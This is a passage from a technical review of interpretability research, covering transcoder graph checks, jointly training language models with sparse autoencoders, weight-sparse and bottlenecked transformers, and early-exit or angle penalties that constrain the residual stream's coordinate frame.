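An easy first check is to build a graph for the same prompt with per-layer transcoders and look at what the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skipped. If the per-layer graph has seven Copenhagen latents in a row, they can safely be merged into one. If a Denmark latent appears among them, the CLT may have skipped a separate step, since that latent has a different meaning. The CLT may also have missed something at a layer where it has almost no active latents but the MLP's neurons matter for the answer. Per-layer transcoders make mistakes too, so where the two graphs disagree, either could be wrong and a closer look is needed.

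The suspected intermediate feature can then be tested by intervening on it in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a CLT graph mainly explains the substitute model, but that interventions are a partly independent check because the original model produces the result. In the Boolean network, this means erasing $e$ to $h$ between the two MLPs. If the answer disappears, the CLT's direct arrow from the inputs is wrong. A layer that amplifies a feature also has to read it, so this test points to a separate step only if the erased feature means something different from the one before it.

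Suppose a graph shows A activating B, which activates C. With attention frozen, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because it acts through the same products that determined the edge, as Ameisen and colleagues explain. Checking whether C also changes is more informative. On 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a latent's influence in the graph and the effect on later latents of removing it. When they made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged substantially over further layers. Long paths therefore need more checking than short ones, and a CLT path with only two steps can still span many layers.

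The last test uses inputs unlike the CLT's training data, as a commenter proposed for the Boolean network. For the software licence, one could reorder the verbs or invent a new licence and compare how the two models' predictions change. The error terms must keep their old values or be left out, because recomputing them for the new prompt would automatically make the models match again. If the predictions change differently, this shows that the CLT's mechanism doesn't generalize as the model's does. Matching changes are weaker evidence that the mechanisms are the same, as Lange and colleagues replied, because different procedures can agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

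## Training the model for sparse, readable features

SAEs, crosscoders and transcoders all approximate a model that has already been trained. When the approximation is poor, researchers usually build a better dictionary, but they can instead train the model so that a sparse dictionary fits it well. A model that uses few, distinct features might also keep them recognizable from one layer to the next. However, this kind of training can improve a dictionary's scores without making the model easier to understand.

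### Where the gradients go

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\varphi$ the weights of the SAEs. Joint training minimizes the model's prediction loss plus a weighted loss for the SAE at each layer:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\varphi)=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}(\theta)+\sum_\ell D_\ell,\qquad D_\ell=\alpha_\ell\|h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\|^2+\lambda_\ell\sum_i z_{\ell,i}.$$

An SAE fitted to a finished model minimizes the same $D_\ell$, but only over $\varphi$, because the activations $h_\ell$ are fixed data. In joint training they depend on $\theta$, so the model's weights receive a second gradient:

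$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\sum_\ell\left(\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial D_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

Layer 11's weights can't affect the stream after layer 10, so the SAE at layer 10 changes only the model's embedding and first ten layers. The early layers therefore receive gradients from almost every SAE, and the last layer from only one. Blocking the gradients from the SAEs into the model gives ordinary SAEs that train alongside it, which makes a good control.

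In this setup, each SAE is a side branch, and the later layers still receive the original residual stream. In other designs, later computation uses only the dictionary's reconstruction, so the prediction loss also trains the dictionary.

A weak penalty can have little effect on prediction. Suppose prediction is best when a feature has strength 1, and the prediction loss rises by $(a-1)^2$ at strength $a$. Adding a penalty of $0.2a$ moves the best strength to 0.9 and raises the prediction loss by only 0.01. Doubling the penalty moves it to 0.8 and raises the loss by 0.04. Near the optimum, the harm to prediction grows with the square of the penalty, so a result at one mild setting is a poor guide to the effect of stronger ones.

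Experiments that train a model for sparse, readable features have to test separately whether the model's representations changed, whether its predictions got worse, and whether explanations describe its computation more accurately. The last is the hardest to measure, and most of the evidence concerns the first two.

### SAE regularization

Lai and Huang, in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, tried the joint objective on a very small character-level model trained on Shakespeare, with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They placed SAEs before and after every layer, aiming for about ten active latents at each. After training, they discarded these SAEs and fitted new ones, with various settings, to the regularized model and to an ordinary one. They did this for ten pairs of models.

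Fitting new SAEs was sensible because the original SAEs had been trained together with the model, so their scores might not have shown whether the model itself had changed. Lai and Huang compared L0 with the increase in prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. At an L0 of about 50, the loss generally increased less in the regularized models, although at layer 3 regularization sometimes made the SAEs worse. Replacing the activations at all layers together also raised the loss less in the regularized models for the same total number of active latents.

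So the representations did change, and the regularized models reached a slightly lower prediction loss. Lai and Huang suggest that the penalty reduced overfitting, because the models went through a small text several times. That benefit may not carry over to a large model that sees most of its text once. The comparison also matched training steps, not compute. When a reader asked how much computation the SAEs add, the answer was "quite a bit more", with no figure.

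A model can lower an SAE's reconstruction error by shrinking its own activations, and this may barely affect prediction because normalization rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Lai and Huang try to prevent this by dividing the reconstruction loss by the length of the activations. If the loss is a squared error, as in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues that they follow, the division only weakens the incentive to shrink. Halving every activation divides the squared error by four and the length by two, so the term still falls by half. Dividing by the squared length would remove the incentive from the reconstruction term, though the sparsity penalty would still favor smaller activations. Their evaluation is less vulnerable to shrinking than their training loss, since damage to predictions doesn't depend on the scale of the stream.

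### How a score can improve without a truer explanation

Lai and Huang acknowledge that a model could score better by packing several features into each latent. They saw no sign of this in the features they looked at, but they didn't test for it specifically.

Suppose an ordinary model represents "a king is speaking" along $(1,0)$ and "this line is a question" along $(0,1)$. When a king asks a question, the stream is $(1,1)$ and the SAE needs two latents. Joint training could make the model write $(1,0)$ whenever either property is present. The SAE then needs only one latent and reconstructs the stream perfectly. Substituting the reconstruction into the model does no measured damage, because damage is measured against this model's own predictions, and this model no longer separates the two properties along those directions. The L0 and reconstruction scores both improve, but the latent now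 means "king or question".

The model's prediction loss limits this merging only where the next character depends on the difference. The model might also keep the distinction where the penalty has little effect, such as in a very small component of the stream. An explanation written from the latent's strongest examples could miss the merging if most of those examples involve kings.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the classic case of features that seemed to go away and didn't. It replaced the usual activation function in each MLP with

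$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x),$$

where the product is taken neuron by neuron. The softmax makes neurons compete, so a signal concentrated in one neuron passes through nearly intact while a signal spread over several shrinks. Take eight neurons. The input $(4,0,\dots,0)$ produces an output of length 3.5. The input $(2,2,2,2,0,0,0,0)$ also has length 4, but its output has length 0.9.

SoLU alone made the models predict worse. Adding a layer normalization after it restored most of the performance, and more neurons appeared to have a clear meaning than in ordinary models. But the normalization scales both outputs in the example back to the same length. A feature spread thinly over many neurons can therefore pass through SoLU as tiny activations, which are too small to appear among a neuron's strongest examples, and then be scaled back up. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU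 probably made some features easier to read by hiding others.

The representations had changed and prediction was only slightly worse, but the readable neurons accounted for only part of the computation. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites this problem as the weakness of soft sparsity. Its model sets the losing neurons to exactly zero so that normalization can't restore them.

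An SAE can also score well for interpretability without reflecting anything the model has learned. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which SAEs trained on randomly initialized transformers scored almost as well as SAEs trained on real ones. In other experiments, dictionaries with random directions or activation patterns matched trained SAEs on explanation quality, classification and causal editing. A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, so its SAE's score must come from the text and the SAE itself. A higher score after joint training therefore doesn't by itself show that people understand the model better.

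### Adapting a finished model to its SAE

Joint training from scratch is out of the question for most existing models. A method from early 2025 keeps a trained SAE fixed and adjusts the finished model around it. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a small trainable correction:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048, then $B$ can be 2,048 by 64 and $A$ 64 by 2,048. Together they have a sixteenth as many entries as $W$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to minimize the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

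On Gemma Scope SAEs, this removed 30 to 55% of the extra prediction loss that inserting an SAE causes, and it improved several other measures of SAE quality. The researchers estimate that it is ten million times faster than earlier proposals for training more interpretable models with SAEs. The estimate does not come from a timed comparison at equal quality, and much of the speed advantage comes from starting with a model that is already trained.

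How much the representations change depends on where the adapters are. If the adapters are only in layers after the SAE, the SAE's input and latent activations stay the same, and the later layers learn to work with the reconstruction. The adapted model predicts better than an unadapted model with the SAE inserted.

The explanation describes the adapted model better, because that model runs on the SAE's latents, but it may describe the original model worse. For example, if the SAE has no latent for Denmark, the adapted layers might learn to go straight from Copenhagen to Danish, skipping the Denmark step. This would be similar to the shortcuts that Lange and colleagues found in cross-layer transcoders.

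### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparse activations don't guarantee simple computation, because a layer with only ten active features could still connect each of them to everything in the next layer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore made the weights sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also constrained the activations, but more mildly, keeping about one in four.

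To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that still reached a target loss with everything else fixed at its average activation. At equal pretraining loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

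In the sparse model's circuit for closing strings, the first layer's MLP writes two features to the residual stream, each on its own coordinate. One detects any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Both features stay on the same coordinates until layer 10, where an attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

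One circuit doesn't show how common this is, but weight sparsity gives a reason to expect more of it. An arbitrary rotation of the whole residual stream requires connections between nearly every pair of coordinates, and a weight-sparse layer has few connections. Such a layer should therefore have difficulty producing the shared rotations that Oskin found in ordinary models. Features could still jump between layers, because moving a single feature from one coordinate to another takes only a handful of weights. These models are public, so researchers could measure their concept vectors to test whether drift is smaller.

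For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but prediction worse. Larger models improved this trade-off. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a wider model had smaller circuits and predicted better. But Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match frontier models.

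In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to pretrain a special model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean. They are clean because a zero weight rules out an interaction completely. In a dense model, two unrelated features usually have some small connection, and it is hard to tell whether it matters.

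**Bridges to dense models.** Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to imitate an existing dense model layer by layer. Before each attention and MLP part, a bridge translates activations between the two models. Its encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest activations, and its decoder is linear. Training matches the translated activations to the real ones. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and trains their predictions to match the dense model's.

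The researchers tested whether a readable change in the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. In one 4-layer pair, they changed the quotation-mark coordinate from double to single and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make `return True` look like `while True`, raised the probability of a colon, but less strongly. These results show that the sparse model's feature corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that both models compute it in the same way.

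### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third task, recognizing questions, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found several ways in which the circuits didn't match what the full models were doing.

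The most informative test used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun equally well by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender. It can't have been relying on the second rule, which gets every same-gender prompt wrong. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and many of the circuits from the 77 runs that reached the target loss used that rule.

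In another circuit, an attention head that looks mainly at the name in the full model paid equal attention to every token after pruning. The circuit still worked because it kept only components that respond almost exclusively to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. Pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of predicting "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version.

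Normalization contributes to this problem too. Suppose ten components each add 0.1 towards the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 10. After rescaling the stream to length 1, the signal is $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.10$. If pruning removes nine of the ten components and shrinks the rest of the stream to length 0.5, the signal is $0.1/\sqrt{0.26}\approx0.20$, so the one remaining component appears about twice as strong as all ten did. When Drori froze the normalization factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Freezing them made one model's circuits generalize better and another's worse, so it isn't a complete solution.

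Drori blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. Drori set removed activations to zero rather than to their averages because zeros gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. One of the original researchers replied that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Another commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, since a circuit that works only when all of them are removed may depend on errors that happen to cancel.

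The 16-fold reduction is therefore good evidence that sparse training changed the models, but weaker evidence that explanations of them are more accurate. Successful predictions about new inputs are more convincing. Gao and colleagues found that one model counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text. This mechanism, unlike the circuit's size, implies that a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

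*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights instead of circuits, which avoids having to prune the model separately for each task. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

### Sparse neurons from the start

Korznikov and colleagues built sparsity into the MLPs of a 5-layer model that writes children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps the eight largest activations on each token:

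$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big).$$

The MLP's output is then exactly a sum of eight known vectors. To score each neuron, GPT-4o-mini described it from the texts that activated it most strongly and used the description to predict which new texts would activate it, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at most | Score |
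|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | All | 0.565 |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | All | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | All | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Width alone doesn't explain the high score. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense one to predict equally well. Across 35 models of different widths and sparsities, loss followed a power law. Under this law, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. All of these models were tiny, so the law may not hold for large ones.

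Here explanations of the MLPs became truer in one sense, because they describe neurons the model computes with rather than SAE latents. Circuits for single predictions were also small, with a median of 12 neurons across 15 examples. But the researchers found these circuits by zeroing everything else, so Drori's objections apply to them too.

Researchers can also use the model to compare dictionaries with a known correct answer, which is rarely possible. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. On average, the closest SAE decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with a neuron's true output vector, compared with 0.709 for the transcoder.

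Some of the drift between matched SAE latents at different layers could come from errors in the dictionaries alone. Suppose a feature keeps exactly the same direction at two layers, and each layer's SAE estimates it with a cosine of 0.465. If the two errors are unrelated, the estimates have a cosine of about $0.465^2\approx0.22$ with each other, far below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Two estimates as accurate as the transcoder's would still reach only about 0.50. SAEs on the residual stream of a large model may be more or less accurate than these examples.

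### A fixed dictionary inside the model

The ParityTransformer of Mack and colleagues has up to 1.3 billion parameters, far more than the other sparse models here. Before each MLP, a bottleneck rewrites the stream as a sparse sum of dictionary directions, and the MLP receives only that sum. Learning and storing a large dictionary at every layer would take too much memory, so the directions are fixed in advance and can be computed when needed. Each latent has a number, and the sign of each coordinate of its direction depends on whether a certain subset of the number's binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. With a stream of 2,048 dimensions, no two directions have a cosine above about 0.04 in absolute value.

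The researchers expected almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions to work, because the model would learn to put meaningful features on them. The results mostly supported this. The bottleneck's latents were slightly better at simple classification than SAEs on a dense model (0.802, against 0.786 and 0.769 for two kinds of SAE), and specific latents almost never fired in place of more general ones. Descriptions of the bottleneck's latents scored lower, at 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for the SAEs. On three known circuits, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to the bottleneck's latents than to SAE latents.

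The models needed far more training to predict as well as dense models. The larger one needed 6.7 times as many tokens and took 1.22 times as long per token, so training took about 8 times as long in total. The smaller one needed 9.4 times as many tokens and took 1.47 times as long per token, or about 14 times as long in total. These are large increases, but well below those for weight-sparse models.

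The argument for truer explanations is that each MLP reads only the sparse code, so the code is a complete account of the MLP's input. The attention heads still read the ordinary stream, though, so a feature could affect the output through them without appearing in the code. Mack and colleagues also tried putting the bottleneck before attention and found that interpretability got worse. Even a complete code doesn't guarantee that each latent has a single meaning. Positive and negative activations of the same latent usually stood for unrelated concepts, so the researchers count them separately.

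*FactorEngram* (2026) adds a memory for short word sequences to a language model and uses the joint objective to make the retrieved memories sparse, but not the rest of the stream. It trains the memory's dictionary together with the model's other weights, using the prediction loss plus a sparsity penalty. The objective has no reconstruction term because the dictionary supplies part of the model's computation and has no existing activation to copy.

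### Ordinary training settings matter too

A model's readability can also change as a side effect of ordinary training settings. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* trained 64 small vision transformers to recognize traffic signs, varying these settings, and then fitted SAEs. The setting with the largest effect was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. When only weight decay varied, the SAEs kept reusing the same few latents below a threshold near 0.01 and used a diverse set above it.

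In the deep layers, SAEs with fewer unused latents and more consistent latents also preserved the models' predictions better. These scores all measure the SAE, so they show that the representations changed, but not that the explanations became more accurate. Repeating the experiment on language models would be worthwhile because their features and tasks are much more varied. When comparing feature persistence in two models, it helps to check their weight decay first, since a difference that looks architectural might come from weight decay alone.

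### The missing experiment

None of this work measures whether features become more stable across layers. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains a crosscoder or a shared dictionary jointly with a language model, lets the crosscoder's or dictionary's loss change the model, and then compares how well features keep their direction or meaning from layer to layer. Multi-layer SAEs, crosscoders and Staircase SAEs share latents between layers but do not change the model. Lai and Huang changed the model, but they used a separate SAE at each position.

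The ParityTransformer comes closest to keeping features the same across layers. A latent's direction depends only on its number and the width of the residual stream, so latent 500 has the same direction before every MLP. But it could still mean "French" at layer 3 and "closing bracket" at layer 9. Comparing the texts that activate each latent at different layers would be an easy first test of this and would require no new training.

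A full experiment would train small language models on the same text in five ways:

- with no dictionary;
- with one SAE shared by all layers, but with its gradients blocked from reaching the model;
- with a separate SAE at each layer, and gradients allowed through;
- with one shared SAE, and gradients allowed through;
- with a crosscoder, and gradients allowed through.

The last two runs, with a shared SAE and a crosscoder, would affect the model differently. Suppose a feature turns by 29° between two layers, as in Oskin's models. The best single direction lies halfway, 14.5° from each, so a shared SAE misses $\sin^2 14.5^\circ\approx6\%$ of the feature's squared strength at both layers. The model can remove this error by keeping the feature's direction the same. A crosscoder reconstructs the feature perfectly whether or not it turns. Its loss rewards features that are active together at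 many layers, but does not reward keeping their directions the same. Comparing the two runs would therefore help to separate keeping the same direction from responding to the same inputs.

After training, the researchers should discard the dictionaries, as Lai and Huang did, and fit new ones with several seeds at each layer as a same-layer baseline. Concept vectors and pseudo-concepts would provide a check that doesn't involve dictionaries. The models should be compared at equal prediction loss and at equal compute, because a model that has learned less might also have features that move less.

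The shared SAE could appear to succeed in at least three unhelpful ways. It could divide its latents among the layers, so that none are shared. It could use one latent for different concepts at different depths, since the loss doesn't measure meaning. Or the model could learn to do less in each layer, which would keep every direction stable because the activations would change little between layers. Deleting individual layers would reveal this last problem, because the predictions would hardly change. For features that avoid these problems, the remaining test is whether intervening on them at different layers has more similar effects than in the model trained without a dictionary.

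## Training the model to keep one coordinate frame

Researchers can also constrain the directions of the residual stream without a dictionary. Every model has one set of directions with a known meaning, the rows of the unembedding, which turn the final stream into a score for each token. Researchers can train every layer towards those directions, or they can choose another basis for the middle layers and leave the output alone. In small models, the first approach distorted the computation in ways that standard benchmarks did not detect, while the second did little harm. Nobody seems to have shown that either approach keeps individual features in the same direction from layer to layer.

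### Early-exit training

Some tokens are easy to predict, and a model could save time on them by stopping at layer 16 of 32 and applying the unembedding there. This amounts to generating text with the logit lens. Ordinary models do it badly, because their training applies the unembedding only to the final layer. Early-exit training adds a prediction loss at other layers:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{CE}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell),\,y\big),$$

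where $y$ is the correct next token, CE is the usual cross-entropy loss and the weights $w_\ell$ add up to 1. All layers share $W_U$, so a direction that raises the score of "Paris" at the last layer has to do the same at layer 16.

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) combined this loss with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training. Applying the loss to all layers at every step slowed training and made the final layer less accurate, so they applied it to a few layers at a time and weighted it more heavily at later layers. They then continued training existing Llama models this way.

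| Measure | Llama 2 7B, before | After | Llama 3 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity, exit at middle layer | 1,900 | 8.12 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Wikipedia perplexity, final layer | 4.32 | 4.30 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| MMLU, final layer | 46.0% | 43.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K, final layer | 14.3% | 12.2% | 54.2% | 45.0% |

The middle layers became readable and the final layer's perplexity improved slightly, but the newer model got much worse at mathematics, a decline that perplexity alone would not have revealed. Some of the decline may come from the extra training data, since the comparison has no control model trained on the same data without the exit loss.

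The same loss is easy to overlook in later work that starts from these models. In *FlexEE*, Xie, Li and Kang (2026) generated text up to 1.27 times faster with the LayerSkip version of Llama 2 7B when the whole model fitted in memory. The model's MMLU score fell only from 43.1% to 42.9%. But the 43.1% was measured after exit training, and the original model scored 46.0% in the LayerSkip tests.

More recent results suggest that the final layer's predictions need not get worse. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) used layer dropout without any exit loss in models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. They skipped later layers more often and reduced the skipping to zero by the end of training. In a model with 3.9 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from exiting three quarters of the way through the layers from 3.834 to 2.143, while the final layer's loss rose only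 from 1.732 to 1.745. With 1.8 billion parameters, the final layer's loss improved from 1.849 to 1.836. Training also took 15 to 20% less computation.

Looped transformers run the same layers several times, so their architecture keeps some of the coordinate frame fixed. The model in *Closing the Loop* (2026) passes the stream through one 24-layer block four times and applies the same unembedding after each pass. Because the block's weights stay the same, its first layer always reads features along the same directions, but features can still change direction within a pass. *Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that giving the intermediate losses more weight improves early predictions and, if the weight is kept within a moderate range, largely preserves the final ones.

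None of these results show how exit training affects the representations. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, note that such tuning can alter representations, but they measured only how closely each layer's output resembles the final layer's. Llama 3 8B scored 0.46 on their measure of how well a model suits early exit, and its LayerSkip version scored 0.54. They also found that Pythia-12B's middle layers became less like its final layer over the course of ordinary training.

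### Why the middle layers might avoid the output directions

Oskin argues that this distance from the output is useful. Attention builds its output from a weighted average of vectors from several tokens. If those vectors pointed along output directions, averaging a token that predicts "Paris" with one that predicts "blue" would add some of each word to the current prediction. Averaging in directions that the unembedding hardly reads avoids this mixing.

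To test this, Oskin took the vectors that attention averages in five ordinary 12-layer models and rotated them slightly towards the output directions. A 10° rotation raised the prediction loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and a 20° rotation 84 times as much. When each token kept its own rotated vector instead of averaging it with others, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14, so the harm came from the mixing. The experiment explains less about MLPs, which don't mix tokens but whose outputs are just as far from the output directions through most of the network. Oskin suggests that MLPs write in these other directions because the content they read already lies in them.

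### Matching the final prediction at every layer

Oskin then trained new models with a method that encouraged using the output directions throughout the network. Like the ordinary models, these had 125 million parameters and were trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text. The averages below exclude failed runs, including four of the nine ordinary runs.

The first penalty compares each layer's logit-lens distribution $p_\ell$ with the final distribution $p_L$:

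$$\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\text{KL}\big(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell\big).$$

Training treats $p_L$ as a fixed target, so the penalty changes the earlier predictions to match the final one. Oskin decoded each layer and measured the angle between its token scores and the model's final scores. In the middle of an ordinary network, this angle was 75°. It fell to 45°, 24°, 18° and then 15° as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 10.

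Predictions got worse at every step. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 0.271 to 0.142, and perplexity rose from 19 to 28. The 0.271 comes from the best of the ordinary runs, but they averaged 0.266, so starting from the best run explains little of the drop.

A layer can match the final distribution only if the model has finished predicting by that layer. In the earlier example about the animal that spins webs, a middle layer has to represent "spider" before a later one can work out "8". The penalty falls when that middle layer scores "8" highly, but not when it represents "spider".

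### A penalty on the angle alone

The second penalty constrains only the angle $\theta_\ell$ between a layer's scores and the final scores, after subtracting the mean from each:

$$\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\cos\theta_\ell-1\big)^2.$$

The angle penalty is easier to satisfy because it doesn't depend on how confident a layer is. Suppose the final scores for three tokens are $(2,-1,-1)$ and a middle layer's are $(0.2,-0.1,-0.1)$. The angle between them is zero, so there is no penalty, even though the final layer gives the first token a probability of 91% and the middle layer gives it only 40%. The first penalty would penalize that difference.

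Oskin trained 15 seeds with this penalty. Eight reached the end of training and six were usable. Their layers came within about 13° of the final scores, and they averaged 0.258 on LAMBADA with a perplexity of 19.5. The distribution penalty at the same strength gave 0.191 and 22.0. Scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, were also close to those of ordinary models. By these measures, moving every layer onto the output directions seemed to hurt performance very little.

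Direct logit attribution told a different story. The final stream is a sum of the outputs $o_k$ of all the attention and MLP parts, plus the token embedding. If $s$ is the final normalization factor and $w$ is the answer token's row of the unembedding, the answer's score is

$$\frac{w\cdot h_L}{s}=\frac{w\cdot h_0}{s}+\sum_k\frac{w\cdot o_k}{s}$$

Each term is one part's contribution, leaving out LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scaling. In ordinary models, the MLPs contributed +255 in total and attention almost nothing. In the six models with the angle penalty, the MLPs contributed +9103 on average and attention −8113. The sizes varied between seeds, but in all six models attention's contribution had the opposite sign and cancelled about nine tenths of the MLPs' contribution.

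Benchmarks couldn't detect this because they depend only on the final scores, and a total of 990 has the same effect whether it comes from $9103-8113$ or from a few contributions that all point the same way. The loss also does little to prevent such growth, because neither the angle nor the normalized stream depends on overall length. Oskin's explanation is that attention still has to mix tokens, and now has to write against the answer to cancel the resulting blur. That fits the earlier rotation experiment, but the attribution shows only that the contributions cancel, not why.

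The cancellation is a serious problem for interpretability even if the model predicts well. If a dictionary gets the MLPs' total contribution wrong by 1%, the error is about 91, or 9% of what remains once attention's contribution is added. In an ordinary model, a 1% error in the MLPs' contribution is close to 1% of the total. An explanation of a single layer could also be badly misleading, because the layer seems to push hard for the answer while most of that push is cancelled elsewhere in the model.

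A second measurement also detected the change. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the stream uses, from the variances $\lambda_i$ along its principal axes:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective number of directions is 2 when two directions have equal variance, but only 1.2 when their variances are 1 and 0.1. The average over the first seven layers fell from about 25 in ordinary models to 14 with the angle penalty, and individual runs ranged from 9 to 21. It is unknown whether the lost directions matter for harder tasks.

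LayerSkip models do not necessarily contain the same cancellation. Their loss compares each layer with the correct token rather than with the model's own final scores. It is also much weaker than Oskin's penalty, which applied to all 12 layers throughout training. By LayerSkip's weighting formula, the exit after layer 16 of Llama 2 7B had about a fifth of the final layer's weight, and it applied on only one training step in eight.

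### Inserting a fixed rotation

Oskin next tried to impose the pattern that ordinary models roughly follow, in which the early layers avoid the output directions and the late ones use them. The angle penalty's target was now 90° for the first six layers and 0° for the last six. With the loss alone, six of eight seeds diverged. One of the other two was nearly as good as an ordinary model, with a perplexity of 20.6, but the other reached only 33.0. Both met the target angles, but in the worse one the first few layers had collapsed to about two effective dimensions. The penalty constrains only the stream's direction, so a model can satisfy it while discarding most of the stream's content.

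The remedy was to apply a fixed rotation $R$ to the whole stream between the two halves. Training never changes $R$, and the later layers learn to work with its output. The dense version mixes all the coordinates, while the sparse version turns each adjacent pair by 90°:

$$(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(-x_2,x_1).$$

| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA | Perplexity | Effective dimensions, early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
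| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Every layer towards the output, angle penalty | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 | 14 |
| Two halves, penalty only | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 | 33.0 and 20.6 | 4–22 |
| Two halves with dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 | 54 |
| Two halves with sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 | 30 |

The rotation made the two-part pattern much more reliable to train. All nine runs with the rotation were usable, compared with two of eight when the pattern was trained without it. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p\approx0.002$ in an exact test). With ordinary training, five of nine runs were usable, so these results don't establish that training with the rotation is more reliable than ordinary training ($p\approx0.08$).

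The rotation may help partly because it makes the 90° target easier to meet. Suppose the output direction for the answer is $(1,0)$. An early layer can write the answer along $(0,-1)$, where the logit lens doesn't detect it, and the sparse rotation can then turn it into $(1,0)$. The model would meet the target while building its answer much as it would without the target. Oskin checked for this and found that a rotation explained only about 38% of the change across the boundary, about the same as in ordinary models. Most of the later content was therefore new, although the check doesn't rule out that the shortcut helped early in training.

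Inserting a rotation doesn't stop features from changing direction, either. Within the first half of the network, concept directions turned by 28.7° per layer, compared with 29.0° in ordinary models. Each layer's own weights cause that turn, and a rotation at one boundary doesn't prevent it.

### Choosing a basis in advance

If the task doesn't determine which directions the middle layers use, a researcher can choose them. Oskin compared two ordinary models trained from different seeds, after aligning them by their unembeddings. Their concept directions were 89.7° apart on average, about the same as unrelated directions. This agrees with McCann's finding that separately trained models differ by an essentially random rotation. Changing the inserted rotation also made no clear difference to LAMBADA accuracy, which averaged 0.263 across 25 runs with 13 different rotations.

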